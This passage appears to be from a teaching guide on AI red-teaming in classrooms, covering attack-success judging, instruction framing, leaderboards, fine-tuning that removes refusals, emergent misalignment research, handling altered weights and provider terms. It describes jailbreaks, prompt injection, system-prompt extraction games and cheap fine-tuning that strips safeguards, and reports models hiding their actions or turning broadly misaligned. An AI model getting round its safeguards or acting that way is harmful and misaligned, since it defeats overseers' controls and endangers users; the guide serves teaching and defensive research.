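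Even two rates per attempt may not be comparable. The tracker counts each user message as an attempt, while Dziemian and colleagues counted a single interaction with an agent, and the Sapienza figure is per conversation. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many claims about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, are based on comparisons of unlike things. A teacher comparing two chatbots should keep the students, goals, attempt limit and judge as similar as possible.

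### When the judge is wrong

In the invented class, suppose the judge recognises every real success but also wrongly passes just 1% of failures. With 995 failures, it will report about ten false successes along with the five real ones. The reported rate will be 1.5% per attempt, three times the true figure, and two out of three reported successes will be wrong. Each student will have about a 31% chance of at least one reported success, so the judge will credit 12 or 13 students when only four or five succeeded.

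A teacher who knows the judge's false-pass rate, *f*, can correct the reported rate, *q*:

p = (q − f) / (1 − f)

This correction is right on average but unreliable for a single class. There could easily be seven or thirteen false successes instead of ten, and with five real successes, the corrected rate would then be about 0.2% or 0.8%. Reading the 15 reported successes and throwing out the false ones is much better.

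An exact-match judge, which looks for a string such as "marigold", takes little compute and is consistent. Like the library's simple output filter, though, it misses a riddle that reveals the word. It can also count a failed attack as a success, for example when a student guesses "marigold" and the chatbot replies that it can't confirm whether the word is marigold. Having students enter the word in a separate box fixes both problems, though a lucky guess would still count. For agents, a rule can check what the agent did. Dziemian and colleagues used a program to check for the harmful action in 39 of their 41 scenarios.

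Human judges can understand a riddle or recognise a harmless answer to a frightening question, but they are slow and disagree with each other. GSMA assigns each submission to three randomly chosen judges and accepts the majority view. If each judge is wrong 10% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. The improvement is smaller if the judges misunderstand the rules in the same way.

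A language model can judge thousands of replies, but people still have to choose what score counts as a successful attack. Dziemian and colleagues used a model to score, from 0 to 10, whether the agent had hidden its actions. A reply had to score above 7 on every criterion to pass. The researchers chose that threshold from experience with earlier contests and did not test it on this one. A model judge also reads text that the student has influenced, so a student might try to manipulate the judge instead of the target.

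Giarrusso and colleagues tested GPT-5 on the related task of recognising jailbreak attempts. They gave it the user's side of 91 conversations in which the jailbreak had worked. GPT-5 recognised 66% of them, and 78% when it also had the list of techniques, which suggests that a model judge needs detailed instructions. But the test included no innocent conversations, so it didn't measure how often GPT-5 would mistake one for a jailbreak attempt.

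Appeals can help correct scoring errors, but mostly when a successful attack was wrongly rejected. In the 2025 contest described in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, AI judges gave instant verdicts, and players could ask experts from the British and American government AI institutes to review them. Players have no reason to appeal when a failed attack is wrongly scored as a success. In a class, staff should therefore read every reported success and a random sample of the rejections.

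### How the instructions change the result

The wording of instructions can affect what red-teamers find. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, of which 38 used people and 190 were automated. The instructions varied in 13 ways, including their length, how precisely they named a risk, and whether they gave examples or defined harm. Two exercises could therefore test the same system for the same kind of harm under very different instructions.

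The researchers then ran an experiment with simulated attackers. They took instructions from five real exercises for people and had a language model rewrite each one for every combination of three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy) and three levels of detail, which produced 45 sets of instructions. The same model then used each set to write 100 attacks for each of five target models, or 22,500 in all. A different model judged the 20,812 valid results.

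| Feature of the instructions | Success rate per attack |
|---|---|
| Names a broad area of harm | 18.3% |
| Names a narrower area | 16.1% |
| Names one specific harm | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

The averages hide differences between types of harm. Naming a specific harm raised the attack success rate only for psychological harm, from 20.7% with broad instructions to 22.7%. For physical harm and loss of autonomy, the rate fell as the instructions became more specific. Feffer and colleagues suggest that narrow instructions can direct an attacker towards the requests that a model is best protected against.

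They also estimated how much each choice mattered after allowing for the others. A typical change in the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, close to the 1.31 for a change of target model. When a model is reported to have resisted every attack, the task given to the attackers may therefore explain the result as much as the model does.

The evidence is stronger for the kind of harm and the level of detail, which the researchers deliberately varied, than for examples and definitions, which came with the five original texts. Those texts differed in other ways too, so the gap between 21.7% and 14.4% may not be entirely due to examples. The length result is based on 45 texts, however many attacks each produced. Repeating the experiment with a stronger model gave the same broad patterns, but no people took part, and students may respond to a brief quite differently.

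The safest approach for a class is to treat the brief as part of the experiment. Students whose results will be compared should get the same wording, and the teacher should keep a copy with the log. One harmless worked example would probably help beginners, though they may all imitate it. A teacher could also give half the class a brief about the secret word and the other half a broader one about anything the library chatbot shouldn't do. With a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, there would be too few successes to compare the rates, but the class could compare what each half tried.

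### What a leaderboard rewards

A leaderboard gives students a reason to keep going after their first success, and a difficult target may need hundreds of attempts. Gray Swan's 2025 contest offered $171,800 in prizes, including $100 each for the first 50 newcomers to break a model, so beginners could aim for something besides the top places. The number of attempts in such contests suggests competition keeps some people interested. But those people chose to enter, whereas a compulsory class will include students who dislike being ranked.

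A ranking may also be a poor measure of skill. In the invented class, where everyone is equally good, about 35 students would tie on zero and four or five would share first place through luck. With the judge that wrongly passes 1% of failures, a student who sent 200 useless prompts would get two false successes on average, enough to beat most classmates who had a real success. Limiting attempts and checking successes before publishing any scores both help with this.

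Repetition is harder to prevent. Dziemian and colleagues found one basic attack that, with small changes, worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on nine models. They had removed exact duplicates from the data, but an attack that differed by a single character still counted as new. The 2025 contest gave each player at most one point per behaviour per model, so players couldn't score twice for the same behaviour on the same model, but they could still earn points by using the same attack on different models.

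Automated attackers have the same problem. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a study of two attack tools, which found 7,132 and 4,282 working attacks. Both tools had checks to encourage variety, but the checks measured differences in wording, and one tool could pass its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. The larger collection was less useful for training a defence in three of four tests. The researchers' system sorts attacks by technique and gives the attacker an extra reward for finding a new one.

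A class leaderboard could use the same idea, with one point for achieving a goal and another for the first success with each family in the Sapienza table. Students would then have a reason to try other attacks after finding one that works. At Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33* contest, a human panel rewarded the most interesting attack.

The 2025 contest banned players from sharing successful attacks until 30 days after it ended. This protects the prizes, but a classroom needs a different rule on copying because students can learn a lot from each other's attempts. A teacher could keep attacks private for one lesson, open the logs at the next, and require students to explain an attack to the class to keep their point for it.

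## Fine-tuning away refusals as an exercise

In some exercises, unlike in the Gray Swan Arena, students retrain a copy of a model until it refuses less or behaves badly in some other way. If they do this through a company's fine-tuning service, the company's rules apply.

### Why more training can undo refusals

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters to make the example answers more likely. For *N* examples with prompts *x* and answers *y*, the training program tries to reduce the loss:

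L = −(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here *p* is the probability the model assigns to the example answer. Unless some of the examples are refusals, the formula doesn't reward the model for continuing to refuse. The parameters behind its refusals can drift, and the loss will still fall as long as the example answers become more likely.

This doesn't explain why models lose refusals sooner than abilities such as grammar. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several proposed reasons. Safety training may mostly affect the first few words of a reply, its effects may depend on a small share of the parameters, or the model may revert towards what it learned in its far larger pretraining. *RefusalGuard* (2026) argues that general forgetting is not enough to explain the loss of refusals.

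Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained two small models from 2024 on 100 ordinary, harmless examples. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 6% of harmful requests before the training and 75% after it. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 69% to 55%. Qwen 2.5 7B's unsafe answers rose from 7% to 64%, while its MMLU score fell by less than five points.

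The researchers also looked at how each layer of the Llama model contributed to the start of its reply. In the retrained model, the signal towards refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal towards complying grew sooner and ended up stronger. Copying the original model's final-layer state into the retrained one restored 97% of the original preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the final layer's state almost determines the next word. Training on only ten safety examples reduced unsafe answers to 0%, which is better evidence that the model had kept what it needed to refuse.

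### Harmful examples, ordinary examples and emergent misalignment

The most direct way to remove refusals is to train a model on examples of complying with harmful requests. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) summarises experiments from 2023 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-Chat, both now long out of date. Ten harmful examples were enough to make the models answer most harmful requests, and the training cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service. The models also complied with kinds of request the examples hadn't covered, so the researchers concluded that the training had removed a general restraint rather than taught new behaviour. Examples that moderation tools did not flag as harmful could have the same effect, so a company can't rely on screening its customers' training data.

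Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals unintentionally. In the 2023 experiments, popular, harmless datasets had this effect, though it was smaller than with harmful ones. A school that fine-tunes a model on its own worksheets to make a homework helper could weaken the model's refusals, so it should test them again after training, even if they were fine in the original model.

In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely. Betley and colleagues described it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), after models they had trained to write insecure code also behaved badly on unrelated tasks. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found the same effect in other conditions, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment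 Is Hard* reports that experts surveyed in advance failed to predict the effect. It also reports that a model can learn the narrow task alone, but that behaving badly in general is a more stable and efficient solution.

A model with emergent misalignment may still refuse harmful requests, so a class that only counted refusals would miss the misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk about the research, Evans describes models that expressed harmful views while continuing to refuse. The reason given for the bad behaviour also matters. When Betley and colleagues changed the training examples so that the insecure code had an innocent purpose, such as a computer security class, the wider misbehaviour did not appear.

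Emergent misalignment is easy to overcount. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes a model that was trained on fiction and then used a storytelling style in other answers, and a judge marked those answers as misaligned. A student who trains a model on bad financial advice should therefore check whether it gives bad answers about other subjects or just keeps bringing up money.

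### What a model can do once it stops refusing

A model that agrees to every request is only as dangerous as what it knows. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tried to measure both parts for the research organisation FAR.AI. They multiplied the share of dangerous requests a model complied with by its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about related knowledge:

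effective dangerous capability = compliance × accuracy

The safety gap is how much this figure changes when someone removes the safeguards. The researchers measured it on Llama 3 models from 2024 with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing safeguards barely changed it. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, although the 70-billion-parameter model complied with many more. With safeguards removed, compliance reached as much as 95%.

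Suppose the smallest and largest models both complied 4% of the time before the change and 95% after it. The small model's score would rise by 0.50, from 0.02 to 0.52, and the large one's by 0.78, from 0.03 to 0.81. The two look almost equally safe while their refusals work, but the large model's score rises more when they are removed. This is a good reason for a class to use the smallest model that can show the effect.

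The score is only a proxy, because the knowledge questions were harmless and picking the right option from a list is easier than giving somebody a working plan. Retraining also did some damage that did not show up in the multiple-choice scores. The retrained models' answers to harmless trivia questions typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower for quality, with smaller losses in larger models. Another method, which edits the parameters without training, left the quality about the same.

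### Defences against retraining

Developers can try to protect a model before release, during fine-tuning, or afterwards. Only protection built in before release helps with an open-weight model, because the developer cannot control what people do with their copies.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine tampering methods in *TamperBench*. They scored harmful compliance from 0 to 1 and rejected any attack that lowered a model's score on a general-ability test by more than 10%. Every model reached a harmful-compliance score of at least 0.74 under the attack that worked best against it. Five of the 21 were versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences. One of them, TAR, lowered this worst-case score by 0.12, but its general-ability score before any attack was only 0.18, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model.

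The researchers then applied seven defences themselves to three models, and none withstood the full-strength attacks while preserving the model's abilities. Some did better against a much weaker attack. After tuning, a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness score of one model, Qwen3-8B, from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences may therefore be useful against accidents and half-hearted attempts, but a determined attacker can train for longer.

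Limiting how much of the model can change during training has a similar weakness. When Guo and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B, the model gave unsafe answers to only 2% of harmful requests after training on 100 ordinary examples, but to 45% after 5,000.

A more promising idea is to filter dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data, which *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues can build safeguards that resist tampering. Removing such a model's refusals wouldn't give it the missing knowledge, though an attacker could still try to train it on that knowledge or paste in a document containing it. Hossain and colleagues tested defences based on refusals, so their results don't count against this approach.

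### Harvard's Homework Zero

In 2025, applicants to CS 2881R, Boaz Barak's AI safety course at Harvard, had to replicate a version of Betley and colleagues' emergent misalignment result, following later work by Turner and colleagues. Barak's *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* gave interested Harvard and MIT students until 4 August, a month before the first class, to submit this entrance test, called Homework Zero. He provided code and submission instructions in an invitation-only repository and offered applicants up to $40 each for computing costs.

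Turner and colleagues had made the experiment cheaper to run and its results clearer. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports small models whose answers were misaligned 40% of the time and coherent 99% of the time, compared with 6% and 69% in earlier work. They also produced emergent misalignment in a model with half a billion parameters. Harvard's applicants used Llama 3.2 1B, about twice that size. Each applicant submitted a replication, which the staff scored.

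The head teaching assistant, Roy Rinberg, explains in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* how the staff selected students. They received 274 interest forms and admitted about 70 students based on homework scores, interest and background. Rinberg says a good assignment is hard to do but easy to verify, and that reproducing a paper's main result fits this fairly well. An applicant has to get the training and evaluation working, while the marker already knows roughly what the result should look like.

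The homework also tested skills the course required. Barak's *CS 2881R* (2025), the course page, says students should be comfortable with Python and able to train a basic neural network. Completing unpaid work in the summer is also a sign of interest, though it puts students with summer jobs at a disadvantage. Without a comparison to the applicants Barak turned away, nobody knows whether the homework picked better students than an interview would have.

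Barak encourages students to use AI on assignments, and Rinberg warned that future tools might make replications too easy. A teacher who copies the idea now should assume that a coding agent can do much of the work. For later assignments, the Harvard staff asked students to add a meaningful twist to the replication. A teacher could ask for the same in an entrance test, then briefly discuss with students why the result changed.

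### Measuring the change against a control

Some changes in a retrained model come from the training examples, but others would follow from almost any further training. In *Emergent Misalignment and Realignment*, a replication from the ARENA training programme, Tennant, Timm and colleagues tried to repair misaligned models with more training. A reader pointed out that training on unrelated text might have worked just as well, by making the models forget their earlier training.

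For a comparison in *Some Generalizations of Emergent Misalignment*, Valerio Pepe, a student on the Harvard course, trained the homework model on ordinary questions with answers written mostly by other AI models. According to the course notes by Chooi, Siwek and Wang, the model's coherence score fell from 86.7 to 75.4 out of 100, while its alignment score hardly changed. An applicant who trained the model on bad advice and saw a similar fall in coherence could easily have blamed the advice.

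For an invented example, suppose a class starts with a model that refuses 97 of 100 harmful test requests. One copy gets the training that the class wants to study. Another copy, the control, gets the same amount of training on harmless examples, with the same settings. The class then gives all three versions the same tests, with 100 questions in each:

| Test | Original | Studied training | Benign control |
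|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 97 | 12 | 90 |
| Harmless requests refused needlessly | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| General-knowledge questions answered correctly | 70 | 66 | 68 |

The model refused 85 fewer requests after the fine-tuning under study, while the control refused seven fewer. About seven of the 85 lost refusals could therefore come from any further training, and the class can attribute the other 78 to the content of the training examples.

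With only 100 requests, these figures are uncertain. If we treat each test as a separate random sample, the control's true loss could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 14 points. The 78-point difference has a margin of error of about nine points, so chance in the choice of requests can't explain it. Training each version several times would show how much the result varies between runs.

The control won't always keep this many of its refusals. If it had fallen from 97 to 30, closer to what Guo and colleagues found, the class could attribute only 18 of the 85 points to the harmful examples. Those examples might still have removed nearly all the refusals by themselves, but the comparison can't show this when the control has lost most of the same refusals.

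The general-knowledge questions test whether the model still works. A model that writes nonsense also stops refusing, and a careless judge could count the nonsense as compliance. When Hossain and colleagues searched only for the attack with the highest harmfulness score, Qwen3-8B's general-ability score fell from 59% to 18%. In the invented class, the score fell by only four points, compared with two in the control.

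Counting refusals of harmless requests, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" (which is about stopping a program), shows whether retraining has made the model less cautious in general. The retrained model refuses almost nothing, harmful or harmless, so it hasn't simply become better at telling the two apart. The same test can expose a defence that works by refusing nearly everything, as the best defences in Anand's class did.

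A hosted judge, like a hosted target, can become unavailable. *Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge* notes that the work behind Homework Zero used a hosted version of GPT-4o that is no longer accessible. A class that can't run its judge locally can keep the replies and score them again later, if its rules on storing harmful text allow it.

### Rules for altered weights

A jailbreak prompt stops working if the provider fixes the flaw, but an altered model keeps its new behaviour as long as somebody has the file. Anyone who has the file can copy it, and no company sees what people ask the model or can suspend their accounts. The class therefore has to supply the controls that a provider normally would.

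Students should keep the fine-tuned model's weights (the trained parameters) on one course machine or restricted server, not on personal laptops or in folders that sync to the cloud. Only the people doing the exercise should have access, and the machine should log their use. Students shouldn't connect the model to email, the web or other tools. The file name should make clear that the model is altered, so that nobody mistakes it for the original.

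The rules have to cover more than the finished model. Many fine-tuning methods save only a small file of changes, which someone can combine with the public original to recreate the altered model. That file and any copies saved during training need the same protection as a full set of weights. So do the harmful training examples, because anyone who has them can repeat the training.

Students shouldn't publish altered weights, even with a warning. Someone using the name bigsnarfdude, who may not have taken the course, published *Emergent Misalignment Model (Harvard CS 2881 HW0)*, which gives bad medical advice. Its model card includes a warning not to use it for real applications, but anyone can download the model and remove the warning. Turner and colleagues also released their altered models, but with better reason, since other researchers could build on them. Thirty students repeating a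 known result would add little by uploading thirty more copies. They can instead publish their scores, their method in general terms and what went wrong.

The teacher should set a deletion date before training starts, and on that date one named person should delete the weights, partial copies, backups and any harmful training data. *Alignment Fine-Tuning Induces Conditional Misalignment* describes how retraining a model to behave well, instead of deleting it, can leave bad behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. Deleting the altered copy and downloading the original again is easier than proving that the retraining worked.

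These rules matter most for larger models and for training that removes refusals of dangerous requests. They would be excessive for a model trained to answer everything in rhyme.

### When a supplied model is enough

Most students don't need to remove refusals themselves to learn that training can remove them. A teacher could put the original, the retrained copy and the control on a server under the names A, B and C, and have students work out which is which. They would have to design tests, choose a judge and notice that a drop in refusals has more than one possible cause. The teacher would look after one altered model instead of thirty. If that is still too much, students can work from a table of verdicts on saved replies, although they then can't try their own questions.

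Students who need to learn how to train a model can run the benign control, in which they prepare harmless examples, fine-tune a copy of the model on them and test it. They might find that this training weakened the copy's refusals, in which case it needs the same rules as any other altered copy.

A teacher can also run the exercise with a harmless refusal. The class trains a small model to decline questions about gardening, then trains it on other subjects and measures how often it still declines the gardening questions. Nobody has to read or store anything dangerous. A refusal that the class taught in an afternoon may be easier to erase than one the developer trained in, so the numbers wouldn't carry over to real safeguards. Students could still see a learned refusal fade while the model's other abilities stayed much the same.

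Training on harmful examples makes sense mainly for students whose research question depends on it, such as whether a new defence works. Before the first training run, they need a plan for handling the weights and the data, and a supervisor who can check both.

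## Provider terms of service and the law

Many of these exercises use a model that belongs to a company. The usual case for setting one without asking the company goes like this:

1. The exercise is educational.
2. It harms no one.
3. AI companies welcome good-faith testing.
4. So the company allows it.

The conclusion doesn't follow, though the first two premises may well be true and the third is partly true. Anyone who opens an account accepts a contract, usually with a list of forbidden uses called a usage policy or acceptable use policy. A company that lets people download its model can attach the same kind of list to the licence. Most of these lists include bypassing safeguards, so a teacher needs permission or an exception that fits the class.

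### What the companies forbid

As of late 2026, the rules of five large developers appear in Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), Meta's use policy for its open-weight Llama 4 models, OpenAI's *Teacher Access Terms* (2026) and the acceptable use policy of SpaceXSI (2026), formerly xAI.

| Company | What users may not do | Way round the rule |
|---|---|---|
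| Anthropic | Intentionally bypass guardrails in its products, for example by jailbreaking or prompt injection | Prior authorisation from Anthropic |
| Google | Generate content that helps to circumvent abuse protections or safety filters | Google may make exceptions, including for educational or scientific reasons |
| Meta, for Llama 4 | Intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures | Meta considers requests case by case |
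| OpenAI, for teachers | Bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations | A separate written agreement with the school, if it allows this |
| SpaceXSI | Jailbreak, or use adversarial prompting or prompt injection | A place on an official red team, or official written consent |

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* lists attempts to circumvent safeguards, along with threats and weapons development, among the uses that the company may prohibit for everyone, not only teachers.

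### Does an educational purpose help?

OpenAI restricts ChatGPT for Teachers accounts to educational work, such as planning lessons and running classroom activities, and also forbids users to bypass safeguards. Because every permitted use is already educational, an educational purpose can't exempt a jailbreak exercise from that ban.

Google comes closest to allowing these exercises. *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* announced that Google may make exceptions for certain educational, artistic, journalistic and academic uses. But the policy gives no criteria and no way to apply, so a teacher can't know in advance whether a homework sheet qualifies.

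Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* also apply to a teacher who builds a chatbot on Google's models. In a version from spring 2025, developers agree not to try to bypass the features that block harmful content, and they are responsible for choosing suitable safety settings. A teacher who lowers an adjustable filter for a lesson is therefore using the product as Google designed it, but a student who tricks a filter is not.

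### Does it matter that nobody gets hurt?

Companies that offer commercial chatbots forbid users from bypassing safeguards even when nobody is harmed, partly because they can't tell from a message what the sender plans to do with the answer. A student who persuades a chatbot to write an insulting poem it had refused to write has broken the rules, even if the student only reads the poem and deletes it.

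Harmlessness matters more when the safeguard belongs to the teacher. Suppose the library chatbot from the earlier example runs on a hosted model, with "marigold" in its system prompt. The librarian made the rule against revealing the word and can let students break it. OpenAI forbids users to bypass measures that "we put on our Services", a phrase that doesn't fit the librarian's rule well. Anthropic refers to bypassing guardrails "established within our products" and gives the example of instructing the model to produce harmful outputs. On a natural reading, neither company is trying to stop students from extracting a harmless word from the librarian's prompt.

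This reading is uncertain because the developer also trained the model to keep an operator's secrets, and that training could count as a guardrail. SpaceXSI's terms are much clearer. They ban jailbreaking, adversarial prompting and prompt injection whether or not the output is harmful, so a secret-word game on its Grok models would need written consent.

In Duke's Hack Your Grade, Bent's students attack her instructions to an OpenAI model. OpenAI published an interview with her about the game, which suggests that the company doesn't mind such exercises, but this doesn't give other teachers permission to run them. Under its teacher terms, OpenAI can still enforce a rule that it has previously let people break.

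Even a permitted game can look like misuse to the provider. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page describes automated systems and human reviewers that look for misuse, including prompt injections. An automated system may not detect that the secret is a flower or that a teacher invited the attack. Students should also stop once they get the agreed word, because the librarian's permission doesn't cover going on to ask the library chatbot for a dangerous recipe.

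Anthropic forbids people to use its products to circumvent the guardrails or terms of other services. A student who asks Claude to write jailbreaks for another company's chatbot could therefore break both companies' rules.

### How welcome is good-faith testing?

AI companies want outsiders to find flaws, but usually on terms that suit professionals better than classes. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* describes how OpenAI vets applicants for a network of outside red-teamers, commissions the work itself and may ask for as little as five to ten hours a year. Because of that vetting, a teacher can't enrol students in the network just by labelling an assignment "red teaming".

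Anthropic's policy on reporting security flaws fits classroom exercises better, but still awkwardly. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic defines good-faith research as testing done "for the sole purpose" of finding a vulnerability to report, whereas a student doing homework also wants to learn and get a mark. Anthropic also asks researchers not to tell third parties about a flaw without giving the company notice, which could prevent a class from discussing it in the next lesson.

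A more accurate version of the third premise is that companies welcome some testing by people who have been invited or who follow a published procedure. Few homework assignments meet either condition.

### A comparison of five providers

Academics face the same problem in their research. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. They listed each clause in Anthropic's terms, which were the most comprehensive, then looked for matching clauses in the other companies' terms and added to the list any clauses missing from Anthropic's.

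The researchers sorted the clauses into 15 broad categories, such as weapons, privacy and misinformation. Anthropic had rules in all 15, OpenAI in 13, Google in 10, DeepSeek in eight and xAI in seven. These counts partly reflect the method, since the categories came from Anthropic's and OpenAI's headings. A company that organised its rules differently could easily look more permissive than it was.

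A provider may prohibit an activity even if the comparison shows no rule against it. Davidson and colleagues gave Google no mark for rules against compromising computer systems, although Google had forbidden content that facilitates malware or interference with other people's infrastructure since at least December 2024. A teacher can use the comparison to find the relevant documents, but shouldn't choose a target because the comparison shows no rule for it.

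All five companies had rules against abuse of their platforms, which often covered breaching guardrails and evading bans. Davidson and colleagues conclude that these rules would prohibit independent work on breaking safeguards, however important it is. That fairly describes the default but omits the exceptions. Google allowed scientific ones, and an earlier xAI policy let people circumvent safeguards with the company's "official blessing".

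The grey areas extend well beyond jailbreaking:

- OpenAI required its own review and approval for national security or intelligence work, but Davidson and colleagues found no direct link to a way of asking for it. A security researcher with military funding might not know whether the rule applied.
- Anthropic restricted systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. This could affect a study of how well models recognise loneliness in social media posts.
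- Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek had rules against impersonating people, which could affect a psychology experiment in which participants don't know whether they are talking to a chatbot.

Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would permit genuine research, even on sensitive subjects, with ethical oversight. The addendum would help academics more than teachers unless it also covered coursework, which often has no research question and never goes before an ethics committee. The study has no interviews with academics, so it can't show how many projects the terms have stopped.

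The terms have also changed. By August 2026, xAI had become SpaceXSI and had replaced its requirement for a blessing with one for "official written consent". A teacher who reuses last year's assignment should reread the terms and save a dated copy.

### Safe harbour

In March 2024, a group led by the AI researcher Shayne Longpre asked developers for two safe harbours that would let researchers test models without first negotiating an exception. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits if they followed the rules for disclosing flaws, and a technical safe harbour would protect them from losing their accounts. The technical safe harbour would probably matter more to a class, because a suspended account is much more likely than a lawsuit.

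In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) then argued to US policymakers that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws. The following February, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that no major developer yet offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law, forbids people to break technical locks that control access to copyrighted works. The US Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years, and in 2024 it considered one for research into the trustworthiness of AI. Researchers supported the exemption in a submission, but the Office recommended against it that October, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, followed the Office's advice.

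The Copyright Office concluded that the researchers' main difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, so an exemption from Section 1201 wouldn't remove them. It didn't dismiss the research as unimportant. Its conclusion is partly reassuring for a class because it suggests this part of copyright law isn't the main obstacle. But the Office didn't declare every jailbreak lawful, and an exemption wouldn't have stopped a company from closing an account.

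The newest attempt is the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, launched on 20 January by HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes for outsiders to report security flaws. A company that adopts the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* promises to exempt good-faith research from conflicting parts of its terms, to take no legal action over it, and to say that the work was done in good faith if somebody else sues.

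Those promises apply only if the adopting company owns or controls the system and researchers report their work to it while its programme is active. Researchers must also design their tests to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to make the system or its users safer. A class that tries a few jailbreaks for marks and tells nobody would have trouble meeting these conditions. Agreeing a plan with the company and sending it the results would give the class a much better case.

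An adopter also can't make promises for another company. If the library chatbot runs on a model from Anthropic, the firm that supplies the chatbot can adopt the safe harbour and let students attack the firm's own instructions and filters, but it can't permit them to bypass Anthropic's safeguards.

CyberScoop reports that participating companies can show a banner on their HackerOne profiles, but HackerOne's statement does not list any adopters. In January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were still running research programmes under their own rules. A teacher should therefore check whether the company that runs the target shows the banner, then read which systems its programme covers.

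### Licences for open-weight models

A downloaded model may still come with rules, even though no company is watching the conversation. In its Llama 4 use policy, Meta forbids intentionally removing safety measures. This rule seems to cover retraining a copy until it stops refusing requests, even if the copy stays on a classroom computer.

In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta invites academic institutions, researchers and others to send a detailed request for an exception if the licence prohibits their planned use. Policies can differ between versions, so a class using an older Llama, as classes at George Washington and Harvard did, needs the documents for that exact model.

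Location can matter too. Meta doesn't license its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, to individuals or companies based in the European Union, though they may use products that someone else has built on one of these models. A student in Rome might therefore be allowed to attack a chatbot that runs on Llama 4 but not to download the model and retrain it. The restriction doesn't apply to people working for a company based outside the EU.

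Other developers use much simpler licences. In August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under Apache 2.0 (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). This standard open-source licence lets people use, change and share the material, and has no list of forbidden uses. OpenAI chose the same licence for its GPT OSS models. The chief executive of OpenUK, a trade body for open technology, called Muse Glimmer's licence "markedly different from Llama" (Saini, *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, 2026).

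Muse Glimmer is too large for many classes to retrain. Hugging Face recommends a data-centre graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, even for a method that updates only a small number of parameters. A smaller model under the same licence would usually be a better choice.

An open-weight model's licence may still restrict what a class can do with it. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy*, for example, forbids users to circumvent the safety filters of a family of medical models, including versions that other people have adapted. A hosting company may also have its own rules, so a class that rents a computer to run a permissively licensed model needs to check those too.

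Critics reply that licence restrictions make little difference once anyone can download the model. Transformer's *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction* (December 2024) argues that Meta can't stop people from misusing Llama, and Meta confirms that it can't see what people type into a downloaded copy. This is a good objection to relying on licences for public safety, but schools still have reason to follow them, because many teachers post their assignments online, where Meta could read them.

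### Who bears the sanctions

A hosted service might penalize a student who breaks its rules. Anthropic, for example, can warn users, slow down or limit their access, or suspend or terminate it. It added warnings to this list in a recent revision, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, which tracks changes to the terms. Triggering one of Anthropic's filters isn't proof of a violation, so a refused message shouldn't by itself get a student in trouble.

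Google notifies people of confirmed violations and can restrict their use of its AI products or their whole Google account if they repeatedly break the rules. A student who does the homework from a personal account could lose access to email and stored files as well as the chatbot. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) let the company close an account without notice and generally without a refund. Google, OpenAI and SpaceXSI all accept appeals, but a decision may come after the assignment is due.

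When a class shares one account, a single student can cause everyone to lose access. If 30 students use the same login and each has an independent 1% chance of triggering a suspension, the chance that the whole class loses access is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. With separate accounts, an average of 0.3 students would be suspended, and each suspension would affect only the student who caused it.

OpenAI and SpaceXSI also forbid users to share their logins, and both hold the account holder responsible for everything done under the account. A teacher who posts a password for the class could lose the account because of a message that a student sent.

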